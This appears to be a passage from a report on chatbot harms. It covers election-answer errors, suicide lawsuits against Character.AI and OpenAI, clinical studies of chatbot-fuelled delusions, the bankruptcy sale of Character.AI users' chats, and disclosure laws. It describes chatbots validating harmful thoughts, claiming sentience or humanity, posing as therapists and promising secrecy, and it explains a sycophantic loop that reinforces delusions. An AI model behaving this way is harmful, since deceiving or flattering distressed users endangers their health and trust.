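Multiplying 21% by 14% would not give the share of adults whom chatbots misled. The survey asked about candidates and ballot issues, while the error rate is for voting logistics and weights seven chatbots equally, although some have far more users than others. People may also ask several questions. If each answer had an independent 14% chance of being wrong, someone who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would make that chance lower.

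In other tests, chatbots' answers were more accurate but left out information. CyberScoop describes a study in which two models made no errors when researchers retested them in 2026 on questions about Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But when asked for the candidates in current primaries for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. Without that link, voters cannot easily tell when a confident answer is out of date or incomplete.

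## Lawsuits, clinical reports and the rules that followed

Companies can use their records to count users in distress, but the records rarely show how any one person became distressed. Lawsuits and clinical reports often do, because the person's chat history survives. However, they only cover cases in which something went badly wrong, and each side in a lawsuit chooses which messages to quote.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

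In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people design fictional characters and talk to them. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. Garcia also sued Google and the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's LaMDA.

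Her complaint is largely about how the company presented its characters. She alleges that the company designed them to seem like real people, that they posed as a therapist and as an adult lover, and that the company offered them to children without adequate safeguards. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects the characters' words, much as it protects a novel or a film.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the app's output as protected speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas expressed in it. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that its factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death.

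That claim never went to trial, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others brought by families of teenagers.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most harmful thoughts and drew him away from his family. The Raines blame features that they say OpenAI built to keep people engaged, including memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued.

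OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, partly by getting round its safeguards. Both sides' claims come from their pleadings and are not court findings.

Outside court, OpenAI acknowledged in a public statement in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. This makes the mechanism in the complaint more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether better safeguards would have changed what happened to Adam.

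More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

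Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight complaints share lawyers and large identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight independent investigations. The number of lawsuits is generally a poor guide to the number of people harmed, since it also depends on publicity and on lawyers' willingness to take cases.

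### Delusions in clinics and chat transcripts

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases at the time. By mid-2025, Morrin and colleagues at King's College London had examined 17 cases, mostly from news reports, in *Delusions by design?*. Common themes were a spiritual awakening, a belief that the chatbot was sentient or divine, and a conviction that it was in love with the user.

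*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) gives a much more detailed account. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. The delusions went away after she was hospitalised and took antipsychotic medication, but they came back three months later.

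The woman's relapse is hard to interpret. A relapse after renewed exposure can be good evidence of a cause, and doctors look for one when they suspect that a drug has side effects. But before her relapse, the woman had kept using chatbots heavily and had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a prescription stimulant, and stimulants can trigger psychosis by themselves. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode.

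In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of transcripts, containing 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may eventually get onto these subjects.

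Most researchers propose a feedback loop as the mechanism, which Dohnány and colleagues (2025) call a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user then writes as if the suspicion were established. The model computes its next reply from the whole conversation, which now includes several turns from both sides that assume the belief is true, so agreement becomes the more natural continuation. Training that favours agreement would strengthen the loop, but the loop could start without such training.

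Psychiatrists have several reasons to doubt "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as radio and television, so a delusion about a chatbot may be an old illness with new content. Heavy chatbot use could also be a result of illness rather than its cause, since someone entering a manic episode may sleep little and write to a chatbot all night. The cases that Morrin and colleagues examined involved delusions but no clear sign of the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of schizophrenia, so the label may cover several different conditions.

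Case reports can show that a harm is possible and how it might arise. In the woman's case, the logs record what the chatbot wrote and when, so nobody has to rely on her memory. But such reports can't show how common the harm is, however many there are, because nobody collects the cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of a delusion or made no difference.

Østergaard and his colleagues searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 (about 0.07%) whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. The true share could be much higher, because doctors had no routine reason to ask about chatbots, but some of the 38 might have got worse without using a chatbot. The patients were also already in psychiatric care, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in the general population.

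### What happened to Character.AI's chats

In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid.

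Character.AI users' conversations were among the assets for sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts to characters that posed as therapists and physicians. The company's data link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and also to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

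Some characters had promised to keep secrets. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups and assured the user that everything would stay "just between you and me". A therapist in a story would likely say this, so a model writing that part is likely to produce the line, even though the character cannot control what the company does with its servers.

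The company's actual promise to users was in its privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In court it argued that the policy already allowed a transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, wanted an ombudsman to advise on the users' privacy, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it.

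The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It was founded one day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order to move the chats without further consent from users. The judge later made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid, and Harrison Dupré identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

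On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character AI users' private chats. They argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the chats. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) notes that they had also objected to a separate licence for Disney.

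Smirks and Pangs won the December auction anyway, with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats move with the platform so people can keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. Both deals still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

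Leaving out under-18 accounts addresses only part of the objection. The states' filing, quoted in Hong (2026), *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also covers chats that people created when they were minors. The exclusion may miss someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18, or a child who gave a false date of birth. Adults' conversations about suicide still go to the new owner.

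The company had also asked for a sale free of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such sales, people with claims against the seller generally have to seek payment from the proceeds instead of from the buyer.

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues worried that people would confide in conversational agents and that someone might exploit what they said. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a more mundane version of this risk. A company can record confidences with no plan to exploit them, then run out of money, leaving those records among the assets it has to sell.

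### Rules on disclosure and companionship

Lawmakers have mostly responded with rules about what a chatbot has to tell its users.

| Law | Applies from | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services |
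| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours to take a break | Publish a suicide-prevention protocol; limit sexual content for minors; report yearly from July 2027 |
| China, interim measures on human-like interactive services | 15 July 2026 | Yes, with a further reminder after two hours of continuous use, in the December 2025 draft | No designs that aim to replace social contact or cause dependence, in the same draft |
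| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None specific to companionship |

The EU duty addresses deception, so it should help most where people don't know that a machine is involved, as with a customer service agent that sounds human. It adds little where the user already knows, and because obvious cases are exempt, a well-known chatbot may not have to display anything. California's rule for adults has a similar gap. Scammers who pass off a chatbot as a person will presumably ignore both laws.

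New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Users may become dependent on such systems, and the evidence that telling them they are talking to a machine reduces this risk is weak. People respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are machines, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment an "AI" label reduced people's trust in the advice but not its influence on them.

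In the Setzer case, Character.AI displayed a notice above its chats saying that everything the characters said was made up. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the character wasn't real, but Garcia's complaint alleges that characters insisted they were human. A character's messages can contradict the notice above them, and people may spend far more time reading the messages.

Timed reminders would also have missed the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial, who grew attached over a month of conversations lasting five to ten minutes a day. A reminder set for two or three hours would never have appeared. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminders could even do harm, because repeatedly telling isolated people that their companion isn't human could deepen their distress. This is an argument, not a trial result, but nobody has shown that the reminders help either.

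The duties to refer people in crisis address a more serious risk and seem easier to defend. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, though, more than 100 referrals were not enough to save one user. Referrals may still help other people, since those who call a crisis line and get help are unlikely to become the subject of a lawsuit. California's yearly reports will include how often companies referred users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users afterwards.

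China's draft went furthest towards regulating the relationship between user and chatbot. It barred providers from making dependence a design goal. That rule comes closer to regulating the training objective than any notice requirement does, although a regulator may struggle to prove what a company intended. The draft also barred providers from sharing users' conversations with third parties without consent, unless another law allowed it. The notice and crisis duties in the New York and California laws do not cover such sharing, so the states challenging the Character.AI sale had to rely largely on general privacy and consumer protection law.
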